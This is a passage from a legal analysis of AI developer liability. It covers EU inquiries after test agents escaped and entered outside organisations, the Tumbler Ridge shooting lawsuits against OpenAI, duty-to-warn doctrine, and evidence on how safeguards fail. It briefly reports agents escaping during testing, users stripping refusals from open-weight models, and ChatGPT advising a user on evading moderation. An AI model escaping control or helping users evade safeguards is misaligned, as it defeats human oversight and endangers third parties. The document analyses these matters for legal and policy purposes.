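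Strict responsibility for a developer's own agents could lead developers to test less or look less carefully at the results, because every incident they discovered could make them liable. Developers run these tests to find out whether a model is dangerous before they release it. Two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, so a company that had not checked its records might never have faced a claim.

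Ramakrishnan's proposal is a sensible compromise. If a model behaves in a way closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, the victim should be able to put the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This resembles the presumption of a lack of effort that Judge Tomka favoured for states. A developer with good records of careful testing could still win. The victim would then bear the loss, which seems hard on a company that had no part in the developer's tests. There is a strong case for making a developer pay for damage its agents do to outsiders during its own tests, even if it was careful, because it chose to run the tests and can budget for accidents. Separate reporting requirements would then have to ensure that it doesn't hide those accidents.

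### The European Commission's inquiries

The incidents also became an early test of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among those risks. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies by 1 September.

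On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that the AI Office had found the documents they had already volunteered insufficient.

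The Act exempts research and testing, so the Commission may have had no power over these tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a lawyer who thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as one that a company has put into service. An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Act does not apply to testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

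The official's argument makes practical sense, because an exemption for research is easier to justify when the research harms nobody outside the laboratory. But Scannell's objection is about what the law required of the developers. Even if the agents' acts were attributed entirely to the companies, the Commission would still need to identify a rule that the companies had broken.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, and that a breach could cost a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. People familiar with the matter suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson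 confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

### Rogue employees, resellers, thieves and modified copies

Suppose an engineer at a developer uses an internal model without safeguards to break into a bank. The engineer had access to the model only because of the job, much as the Mexican officers in the Caire case had access to their barracks only because of their rank. By analogy, the break-in is the company's own act. If the engineer had used an ordinary subscription at home, the company should have the same responsibility as it would for any other customer. The wartime rule on soldiers would make even that the company's act, but it is too harsh for a civilian employer. The rule probably makes sense in war because people robbed by soldiers can hardly be expected to know whether those soldiers are off duty.

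When a business customer resells access to a model, the developer may see the messages without knowing who is sending them. Suppose a firm builds a writing assistant on a hosted model and sells subscriptions to thousands of people, one of whom uses it to defraud widowers. The developer should not escape its duty by putting another firm between itself and the users, just as Uganda remained the Occupying Power in Ituri after Kazini had appointed a governor. But cutting off the whole firm would punish thousands of honest subscribers. A reasonable developer would instead require the firm to identify its customers and deal with complaints, and would check from time to time that it was doing so, because an unenforced contract clause would achieve as little as Museveni's radio message.

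If thieves copy a hosted model's parameters and run the model on their own machines, the developer can no longer see or stop what they do. The thieves are then in much the same position as the rebels outside Ituri, except that Uganda chose to help the rebels and the developer never chose to help the thieves. A victim would have to argue that the developer had guarded the model badly. The more dangerous the model, the better the security a victim could reasonably expect. The developer could still warn people after the theft, and if it stayed silent for a month to avoid embarrassment, the Corfu Channel case would be the obvious comparison.

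In the last case, a stranger downloads an open-weight model, trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests and publishes the altered copy, which someone else uses to attack a water company. The developer has no power over either of them, so under the majority's reasoning about rebels it has no duty to restrain them. Kooijmans's emphasis on who created the situation would make the original release relevant. If the developer knew that people could easily remove the refusals, it could not treat them as much of a precaution and should have considered how dangerous the model would be without them. The stranger is a more obvious defendant, at least in California, where section 1714.46 also applies to those who modify an AI system. But the stranger, too, could blame the human attacker who directed the altered model, and so would not need the defence that the section removes.

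## When a company must stop its users from harming others: the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

In England, most of Canada and nearly all of the United States, a claim against a developer over misuse depends largely on common law, which judges have built up case by case. Its starting rule favours developers, because people must take care not to cause harm themselves but have no general duty to stop others from causing it. Someone who sees a man loading a rifle outside a bank can walk on without telling anybody, and is not liable to the people the man shoots.

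This rule matters most in negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused damage. Without a duty, the claim fails however careless the defendant was. The lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, will test whether OpenAI owed a duty to people whom a ChatGPT user killed or injured.

### Exceptions to the rule

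The best-known exception is a special relationship, a tie to the wrongdoer or the victim that creates a duty to act. The leading case is Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), which *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) takes as a model for AI companies. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They concluded that he needed confinement and notified the campus police, who let him go because he seemed rational and promised to avoid her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

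The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient is likely to be seriously violent must take reasonable care to protect the people at risk if the therapist could reasonably identify them. It did not impose the same duty on the campus police, who had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff.

Four years later, the same court decided Thompson v. County of Alameda, in which a teenager in custody had said that he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood if released. The county sent him home to his mother, and within a day he killed a boy who lived nearby. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because the teenager had not threatened any particular child.

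Custody of the wrongdoer can also create a duty. In Home Office v. Dorset Yacht (1970), seven young offenders escaped at night from a working party on an English island, allegedly while the three officers in charge were asleep. They took one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the officers owed a duty to the second yacht's owner because they controlled the boys and could easily foresee that escapers on an island would take a boat. Lord Diplock limited the duty to property near the place of detention that the boys were likely to steal or damage while escaping, so on his view the officers would not have been liable for a burglary in London a year later.

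A person can also be liable for negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to someone likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to an obviously drunk friend.

Finally, someone who had no duty to help may acquire one by starting to help. If a railway posts a watchman at a crossing for years without being required to, and then removes him without notice, drivers may take his absence to mean that no train is coming. A company that voluntarily starts protecting people must do so with reasonable care, at least where carelessness would increase the danger or where others rely on the protection.

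### The shooting and the banned account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI accepts several of the central facts. It closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, after its systems flagged her conversations. Its staff considered telling the police and decided against it. According to Lior, OpenAI said the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the shooting. Fortune (2026) reports that the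 company approached the police at that point. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised in a local newspaper for not alerting the police to the banned account.

The plaintiffs give a more damaging account of the decision in June. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), they allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town. Complaints from September 2026 say that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and political contacts, overruled the investigators. Chris Lehane leads that team, and the complaints allege his own part "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

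Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He says that the investigators report to him and that neither politics nor public relations influenced the decision. These denials concern who made the decision and why, so they don't rule out that some investigators wanted to call the police and somebody more senior disagreed.

McIntyre (2026), in *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT*, reports that Van Rootselaar went from writing violent fantasies to discussing attacks on real places. The date of that change matters to the plaintiffs' case. If she discussed real places on her first account, OpenAI's staff could have read those messages before deciding not to call the police. If she did so only on her second account, the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI should have found that account.

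### Did OpenAI owe a duty?

The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police. In early December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it doesn't have the special duty a therapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

OpenAI differs from a therapist in several ways. A therapist takes responsibility for a patient's treatment, usually meets the patient in person and has training in mental illness. OpenAI provides a general service to millions of people and knows most of them only as accounts. Many use ChatGPT to write fiction, some of it unpleasant. If supplying the service alone created a special relationship, OpenAI would have one with every user, and an email provider might too.

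The comparison is closer for an account that people at OpenAI have reviewed. Kwon says that the investigators work with experts on mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. It would be odd for OpenAI to cite this expertise to defend its decisions and then argue that it cannot judge whether a user is dangerous. The plaintiffs could argue more narrowly that the relationship arises only once trained staff have examined an account and found a serious danger. But a therapist's duty also depends on having taken on the patient's care, and an investigator who only reads a user's messages has not taken on that user's care.

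Under Californian law, the plaintiffs cannot avoid this problem by arguing that a duty would be good policy. They first need a special relationship or some other recognised source of the duty. In Brown v. USA Taekwondo (2021), the California Supreme Court held that policy considerations such as foreseeability, moral blame and the burden on the defendant can limit a duty to protect but cannot create one.

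Even a therapist's duty might not have covered Tumbler Ridge. It would have applied only if Van Rootselaar had threatened reasonably identifiable people, and Thompson suggests that a general threat against children in a town is too vague. A threat against a named school would be much more specific, although it might still not identify any particular student. The plaintiffs could also argue that Thompson reflected the needs of a public programme for releasing young offenders, which would become harder to run if every release required warnings, and that OpenAI had no such rehabilitative purpose.

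OpenAI's emphasis on immediate danger is less persuasive. Tarasoff required a serious danger of violence, and people can plan a serious attack for months. Waiting until danger is immediate makes sense for someone who will keep watching and can act if the danger grows. But by closing the account, OpenAI gave up its main way of seeing what Van Rootselaar did next. June was therefore likely to be its last good chance to alert anyone, unless it recognised her when she came back.

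The other exceptions help the plaintiffs less. OpenAI could ban Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT, but it had no custody of her and could not keep her away from a school. Dorset Yacht is a better precedent for harm a user does with the model itself, such as breaking into a computer network, because the developer can stop that activity by closing the account.

Negligent entrustment raises a similar difficulty. Van Rootselaar used guns to kill people, so the plaintiffs would have to show that her use of ChatGPT contributed to the attack. OpenAI had also taken the service away from her once it knew she might be dangerous. She regained it by opening another account, which is more like copying a car key after the owner has taken the car back than like borrowing the car. The entrustment claim would be stronger if a competent company would have noticed that both accounts were hers.

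The plaintiffs could instead argue that OpenAI undertook to protect the public. Bond quotes a blog post in which OpenAI stated that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But OpenAI published the post after the April lawsuits, so nobody in Tumbler Ridge could have relied on it before the shooting. The police did not know about the account, so they could not have relied on OpenAI to watch it. It is also hard to see how reviewing the account made Van Rootselaar more dangerous. Unfortunately, this doctrine also gives developers a reason not to promise the public any protection, since they could be held liable for failing to provide it.

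If the law of British Columbia applies, a court would start from different precedents. In Childs v. Desormeaux (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to people injured by a guest who drove drunk. It said a duty to act can arise in other situations, such as when a defendant invites people to take part in an obvious risk that it created or controls, or runs a business that serves the public. Bars, for example, owe a duty to road users because they profit from selling alcohol and can see when a customer has drunk too much. The plaintiffs could compare ChatGPT to a bar. OpenAI could answer that alcohol predictably makes people worse drivers, whereas talking to a chatbot does not predictably lead people to commit murder.

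### Refusals and design changes

The plaintiffs also claim that updates in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to get violent content from ChatGPT. In many American states, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, so a claim about ChatGPT's design may succeed even if a claim about failing to call the police fails. Lior notes that it is still unsettled whether AI should count as a product for this purpose.

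According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and suggested over 500 times that she seek professional help. The company also says she complained about the updates and threatened to use another company's model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. If that is right, it is good evidence against the claim that the updates made ChatGPT more useful to her.

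The number of refusals is harder to interpret. It shows that the safeguards often worked, but a user could receive 1,800 refusals and still get a dangerous answer to the next prompt. Bot Mutiny cites a finding by *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT gave her advice on avoiding OpenAI's moderation systems. The number also helps the plaintiffs, because hundreds of refusals give a developer a clear reason to look more closely at a user. OpenAI may therefore have to explain why the refusals on the second account did not lead anyone to examine it.

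### Aiding and abetting

The victims and their families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting. This claim does not depend on a special relationship, because it treats OpenAI as having helped the wrongdoer. It requires much greater fault than negligence does.

The US Supreme Court explained the requirement in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). Relatives of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law. They said the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a defendant must have consciously and culpably taken part in the wrong in a way that helped it succeed. The companies had no special dealings with Islamic State, and failing to remove the group was not enough without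 some independent duty to remove it.

The Court drew on an older case about a woman who lived with a burglar. For years she kept accounts and typed letters for his business, and shared in the wealth. When he killed a householder during a burglary, she was liable for the death, although she was not there and did not know he would kill anyone. Her long and regular help made it reasonable to infer that she knew what kind of enterprise she was supporting.

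Later rulings have made such claims harder to win. In Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (2025), Mexico argued that American gunmakers had aided illegal sales to traffickers by doing too little to stop dealers they knew were breaking the law. The Court unanimously held that Mexico's allegations amounted to indifference and did not show that the gunmakers had joined in the illegal sales. In Cox v. Sony (2026), it held that an internet provider was not liable for copyright infringement merely because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing. All three rulings concern federal law, so they do not settle the Tumbler Ridge claims, which rest on the law of California or British Columbia. However, an American judge is likely to find their reasoning persuasive.

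Unlike Twitter, which mostly carried what Islamic State wrote, ChatGPT composes an answer to each user. In Taamneh, the Court also left open the possibility that a company could be liable if it provides an ordinary service in an unusual way or supplies something exceptionally dangerous. If a chatbot repeatedly helped a user choose weapons and plan a route through a school, its replies would be much closer to help with the crime than a hosted video would be.

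But the plaintiffs also have to show that OpenAI knew what it was helping with. Its staff reviewed Van Rootselaar's first account and then closed it. OpenAI says none of them knew about the second. So it may be that no one at OpenAI ever knew she was planning violence and continued to help her. The plaintiffs could try to prove that somebody did know about the second account. They could also argue that what ChatGPT processed counts as OpenAI's knowledge, but a court that accepted this would make developers responsible for knowing the contents of every conversation.

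The International Court of Justice made a similar distinction in the Bosnian case, when it found that Serbia was not complicit in genocide but was responsible for failing to prevent it. Van Rootselaar's victims may also find the less serious accusation easier to prove, but unlike Bosnia, they have no treaty that establishes a duty to prevent the harm.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in March 2026. In April, seven families sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. On 2 September, another thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in the federal court in San Francisco. David Eby, the province's premier, said the new cases were filed because OpenAI walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*,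 2026).

OpenAI wants Canadian courts to decide the claims. American judges can dismiss a case if another country's courts are much better placed to hear it, and they give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to a local plaintiff's. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) reports that a Californian court cannot summon many of the witnesses.

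The argument for hearing the case in Canada is reasonable when it concerns the causes of the shooting. It is much weaker on what OpenAI knew and why it did not call the police, since the people who can answer those questions work for a Californian company. The location also affects how much money is at stake, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, whereas American juries can award far more. Dismissing the case on this ground would move the dispute to Canada without deciding whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

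The province itself sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September. It asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province seeks damages for costs such as mental health care and a replacement for the school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. It alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, and cites whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*.

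In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, Lee says the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. The province also has a problem that the families do not. American courts often refuse to let a government recover the cost of ordinary public services from a wrongdoer, because taxpayers normally bear that cost. The order it seeks to change OpenAI's practices may therefore be the more important part of the claim, since it would affect other users and towns.

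The province has also had difficulty getting evidence. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports a complaint by its attorney general, Niki Sharma, that OpenAI would not give it the shooter's conversations. OpenAI and its co-defendants later asked the American court to keep the conversations sealed, citing the RCMP's criminal investigation, an American law on stored communications and the province's privacy law. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused. Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and OpenAI had not shown that the law on stored communications applied to ChatGPT. She allowed only narrow redactions, for operational guidance on making weapons and references to third parties. The amended complaints were due on the public record on 8 December, but the two sides still had to discuss how much of the complete chat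 logs to seal.

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. OpenAI's requests for dismissal will raise that question before any trial. At that stage, an American judge normally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. A ruling against OpenAI would therefore mean that the company could be liable if Lehane or Altman had overruled anyone, but it would not establish that either of them had.

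### Other cases about violent users

By September 2026, people had filed more than thirty other lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users, most of them about ChatGPT. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 filed one of them. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she claims ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI from her claim.

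In the Florida case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument is much harder to make over Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had considered calling the police. The Florida case may instead depend on what ChatGPT wrote, and free speech is a more natural defence to a complaint about a chatbot's answers than to one about a company's failure to warn.

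Florida has separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous and of marketing it as safe, including for children. This suit avoids much of the argument over whether a company must protect third parties from its users, because a company's duty not to mislead its own customers is far better established. The state's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the university shooting.

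A California court has ordered OpenAI to lock an alleged stalker's account. An order like this avoids some of the hardest problems in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The court identifies the account and tells the company what to do, so the company doesn't have to guess which of its millions of users is dangerous, and it has the court's authority for shutting someone out. But a court can make such an order only after a victim knows enough to ask for one, and nobody at the school knew about Van Rootselaar's conversations. Locking one account also does little good if the user can open another.

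### The same facts under the International Court of Justice's approach

In the international decisions on prevention, a state's responsibility depends on what it knew, what influence it had and what it did. OpenAI would have difficulty defending itself on these points if an equivalent duty applied to it.

The evidence that OpenAI knew of a danger in June 2025 is more direct than the evidence of Albania's knowledge in the Corfu Channel case. The judges had to infer from lookouts and an experiment at a monastery that Albania knew about the mines, whereas OpenAI's staff had Van Rootselaar's conversations in front of them. They did not know whether or when she would attack, but under the Bosnian judgment it is enough to know of a serious risk. The dispute would be about whether the conversations revealed such a risk or only disturbing fantasies.

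OpenAI had the capacity to close an account and to alert people with the power to act. It could not arrest Van Rootselaar or take away her guns, but a failure to warn can be enough for responsibility. Albania was responsible because it failed to warn the British ships, not because it failed to remove the mines.

OpenAI took one measure, banning Van Rootselaar's account, so it did more than Serbia, which had shown no effort to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. Closing an account is a reasonable response to somebody who uses a model to write phishing emails, since it interrupts the harm. It does much less to stop somebody who may shoot people, because she can do that without the model. The Congo judgment suggests that what happened after the ban also matters, since Uganda issued an order and did not check whether anyone obeyed it. If OpenAI made no serious attempt to find out whether users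 it had banned for planning violence had come back, its ban would have a similar weakness. If it did try and Van Rootselaar evaded a competent system, the failure to find her would not by itself show a lack of diligence.

Under the Corfu Channel principle in international law, a state's control of territory and knowledge of its harmful use are enough to require it to act for the benefit of strangers. A common-law court, by contrast, first looks for a special relationship or another exception. If it finds none, it can dismiss the claim without considering how much OpenAI knew or how easily the company could have called the police.

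However, the common law is not more lenient in every respect. If a duty exists, the jury in an ordinary negligence case decides what a reasonable company would have done, which is close to due diligence. Plaintiffs in an American court can also demand internal emails and question the people who wrote them. The International Court of Justice has no comparable power to force a state to open its files, which is why it allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence. The families may therefore learn who decided what in June 2025, and would then need fewer inferences than Britain did. But they would have to show that a warning would probably have prevented the shooting, while Bosnia only had to show that Serbia had means of trying to prevent the genocide and did not use them.

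The comparison with states is also limited because OpenAI had no authority over the place where Van Rootselaar carried out her plans, even if she discussed them on its servers. The mines were in Albania's own waters, and the looters in Ituri were in territory that Uganda occupied. A better comparison is with a government that knows a gang is using its territory to prepare a raid on a neighbour. This fits reasonably well if Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT to prepare the attack. If she only expressed violent feelings to it and planned the attack elsewhere, OpenAI would be more like a bystander who overheard something alarming.

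### Should the law create a duty to protect?

Lior argues that courts should recognise a limited duty for AI companies, modelled on Tarasoff. A company with special knowledge that a user is dangerous would have to take reasonable steps to protect people, such as restricting the account or alerting the police. This would extend to AI companies a duty that many therapists already have. Twenty-nine American states require therapists to warn or protect, and another seventeen allow but do not require them to disclose threats.

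Lior argues that the duty should be easier to accept for AI companies than for therapists. A therapist who warns a victim has to break a professional promise of confidentiality, while the norms that protect conversations with a chatbot are weaker. She also thinks negligence is a more manageable basis for claims than product liability, because a court can examine what people did when they received a warning without having to explain why an opaque model produced a particular sentence.

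The point about confidentiality removes one objection to making companies disclose what users tell them, but it does not explain why they should have to. Therapists owe confidentiality because patients depend on them and tell them things they would tell nobody else, and the same dependence helps to make the relationship special. If conversations with ChatGPT deserve little confidentiality because OpenAI is just a supplier, that is also a reason to think OpenAI has no special relationship with its users. Users could reasonably expect more privacy if their conversations were intimate enough to create such a relationship.

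Lior's better argument rests on what the company knew. In the Tumbler Ridge case, software flagged the account and people then reviewed it, so there is no need to ask whether a company should read everyone's messages. Requiring a company to act on a danger that its own staff have recognised would extend Tarasoff only modestly. It would also fit common moral judgment, since most people would blame someone who had good evidence of a planned school shooting and kept quiet, whether or not that person was a therapist.

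She acknowledges serious difficulties. Even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and the staff who review conversations may know less about it. They also see far more people than any therapist. Violent language is common online, so many of the users they report will be harmless. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks ChatGPT to help with a short story narrated by a school shooter, and sets it in her own school because she knows the corridors. If the company calls the police, armed officers may arrive at her house. The consequences could be worse if her family already has reason to fear the police.

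If companies are liable for staying silent but never for making a mistaken report, they will report too often, and the police may miss the few warnings that matter. One solution is to judge a company by whether it used a competent process, as a due diligence standard does, so that it isn't liable merely because a user it chose not to report became violent. Requiring qualified people to review a conversation before anyone calls the police would also help, though it would have made little difference in June 2025 if the plaintiffs are right that OpenAI's specialists had already recommended a call.

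Another option is to permit reports without requiring them, as seventeen states do for therapists. That would protect a company that calls the police in good faith, but it would not make a company report a user when doing so might embarrass it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to leaving such decisions to companies. He told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems.

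A duty to report could also give governments access to private conversations. People ask chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and legal troubles, and a broad duty would give companies a reason to search these conversations for signs of danger and report what they find. Lior warns that governments could misuse the information, and that some arrangements might violate the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. She would therefore limit the duty to conversations that automated systems flag as potentially dangerous. She expects companies would then prevent their staff from accessing other conversations.

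This narrow duty could still discourage companies from monitoring their users, because they could reduce their risk by employing fewer reviewers or setting their systems to flag less. Lior thinks courts would reject such wilful blindness because the dangers are now well known. She cites Gavalas v. Google, in which a father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. A company that ignored so many warnings could hardly defend itself by saying that no employee had read them.

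A company that never built a system capable of producing the warnings is a harder case. A court would have to hold that the company should have monitored its users, which is a much larger step than requiring it to act on what it had found. International law does require states to look for danger, but a state can check a river for pollution without reading anyone's private messages. For AI companies, a duty to look for danger is the best answer to the objection about incentives, but it would also strengthen the objection about privacy.

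## How much control developers keep after release

A developer can look for dangerous users only if it can see what people do with its model, and that depends on how it released the model. Even among hosted models, a company that runs its own chatbot sees more of what users do than a company whose model runs on another firm's servers.

A developer may keep four powers over a released model: to see how people use it, refuse particular requests or customers, withdraw access, and repair faults discovered later. In the terms used in international decisions on prevention, the first power affects what the developer knew or should have known, and the other three are its means of influencing the people who do harm.

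### Four forms of release

| Form of release | See | Refuse | Withdraw | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Conversations and account details | Particular requests and particular users | Accounts, features or the whole model | Changes reach everyone at once |
| Access through an interface for programmers | Requests and answers, but often little about the people behind them | Particular requests and business customers | A business customer's access, which also cuts off its users | Changes to the model reach everyone, but not changes to customers' own software |
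| A model hosted by a partner | Whatever the partner agrees to share | Depends on who runs the filters and accepts customers | Depends on the contract with the partner | Works once the partner installs the new version |
| Open weights | Nothing about copies that others run | Only through trained refusals, which people can remove | The developer's own download page, but no existing copies | The developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to use it |

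A developer that runs its own app has all four powers. Ramakrishnan lists some ways to use them, including having software and staff watch for suspicious patterns, verifying a user's age or profession before unlocking certain abilities, and suspending users who try to get around the developer's safeguards against misuse.

Most of these powers remain when a developer sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model, but the developer loses much of the context. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that companies selling access this way can monitor use but have only a narrow view of its purpose. If a firm's software uses a model to summarise thousands of medical letters, the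 developer may be able to read the letters and the summaries, but it cannot easily tell whether the firm is helping doctors or choosing patients to blackmail.

Some developers also let business customers retrain a copy of the model. Retraining can weaken the safeguards, but Ramakrishnan notes that the developer can still shut down the retrained copy if it notices the problem.

When a cloud company hosts the model and sells access to it, its contract with the developer determines which powers each company has. If the cloud company deals with the customers and keeps the records, the developer may hear about a fraud only when the cloud company reports it. A careful developer would check on the cloud company, as it would on a reseller, and require it to install repaired versions promptly.

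A developer's control over its own service is less useful if it also publishes the model's weights. Z.AI, for example, sells access to its GLM models and publishes their weights. It can ban a fraudster from its service, but a fraudster with enough computing power can then download the model and carry on.

### How well safeguards work

Refusals give developers little control if users can easily get round them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by having its staff pose as attackers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the staff found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. These attacks worked for many kinds of malicious request, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

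However, the attacks had become much harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to defeat the safeguards of another system released six months later. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Most fraudsters and stalkers are not experts in attacking AI, so safeguards that an expert can defeat in a day may still stop most of the people who would misuse the model.

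AISI found that how well a model resisted attack depended mainly on how much effort the company had put into its defences, and had almost no connection to how capable the model was. This helps anyone trying to prove that a developer was careless. A developer could blame the state of the technology if all safeguards failed equally quickly, but it has to explain why its own fail in minutes when a competitor's last for hours. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of reliably defeating the safeguards of four leading models varied more than a hundredfold, and that two of the models withstood every attack.

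The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time. Developers were making progress by training models to resist attacks and combining several safeguards, so that one might catch what another missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some misuse is hard to detect, and that enforcement can hinder useful safety research.

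An obligation of result would therefore be unreasonable, since even a careful developer will sometimes fail to stop a skilled attacker. But developers can't argue that safeguards are pointless, because good ones make misuse much harder.

### What developers report about misuse

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026). That was almost eight times the 1.45 million listed in the January version of the page for the previous six months.

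It is hard to tell how many dangerous people these bans stopped, because the figures include accounts that broke Anthropic's terms of service or its rules on where it offers its models, and one person can open many accounts. The increase could reflect more misuse, more customers or stricter enforcement. A court would also want to know how much misuse Anthropic missed, which a count of bans doesn't show.

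Older figures give some idea of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals in the second half of 2024. Anthropic therefore reversed about 4% of appealed bans and about 0.14% of all bans. The true error rate may well be higher, because people banned by mistake can switch to another chatbot instead of appealing.

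OpenAI's case studies illustrate how much the developer of a hosted model can see. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam run from Cambodia, in which a network of accounts posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia. OpenAI banned the accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people who used invented American and Chinese immigrant identities to spread criticism of the United States. They also asked ChatGPT to write and polish their internal work reports, so OpenAI could see documents that investigators rarely get.

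But developers often have an incomplete view of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that such groups also rely on websites and social media, and may use different AI models at different stages. One developer might see only requests to translate friendly messages, while another sees only requests for ordinary software. Neither would have much reason to suspect fraud unless they shared information.

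### An invented example: finding violent users

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. All the numbers in this example are invented. An automatic filter flags 90% of the people planning violence and 0.1% of everyone else. Staff review every flagged account and pass on 95% of those belonging to people planning violence and 0.1% of the others.

| Stage | People planning violence | Other people |
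|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged accounts | 900 | About 1,000,000 |
| Accounts that reviewers pass on | 855 | About 1,000 |

Only about one in 1,100 of the people the filter flags is planning violence, because harmless users far outnumber dangerous ones. If the law required the company to report every flag, the police would receive a million names, more than they could investigate.

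Human review changes this. Of the roughly 1,855 people whom reviewers report to the police, 46% are planning violence, and the police could reasonably act on reports that accurate. A duty to report is therefore defensible only if it applies after a competent review. Even then, the police might question about 1,000 harmless people.

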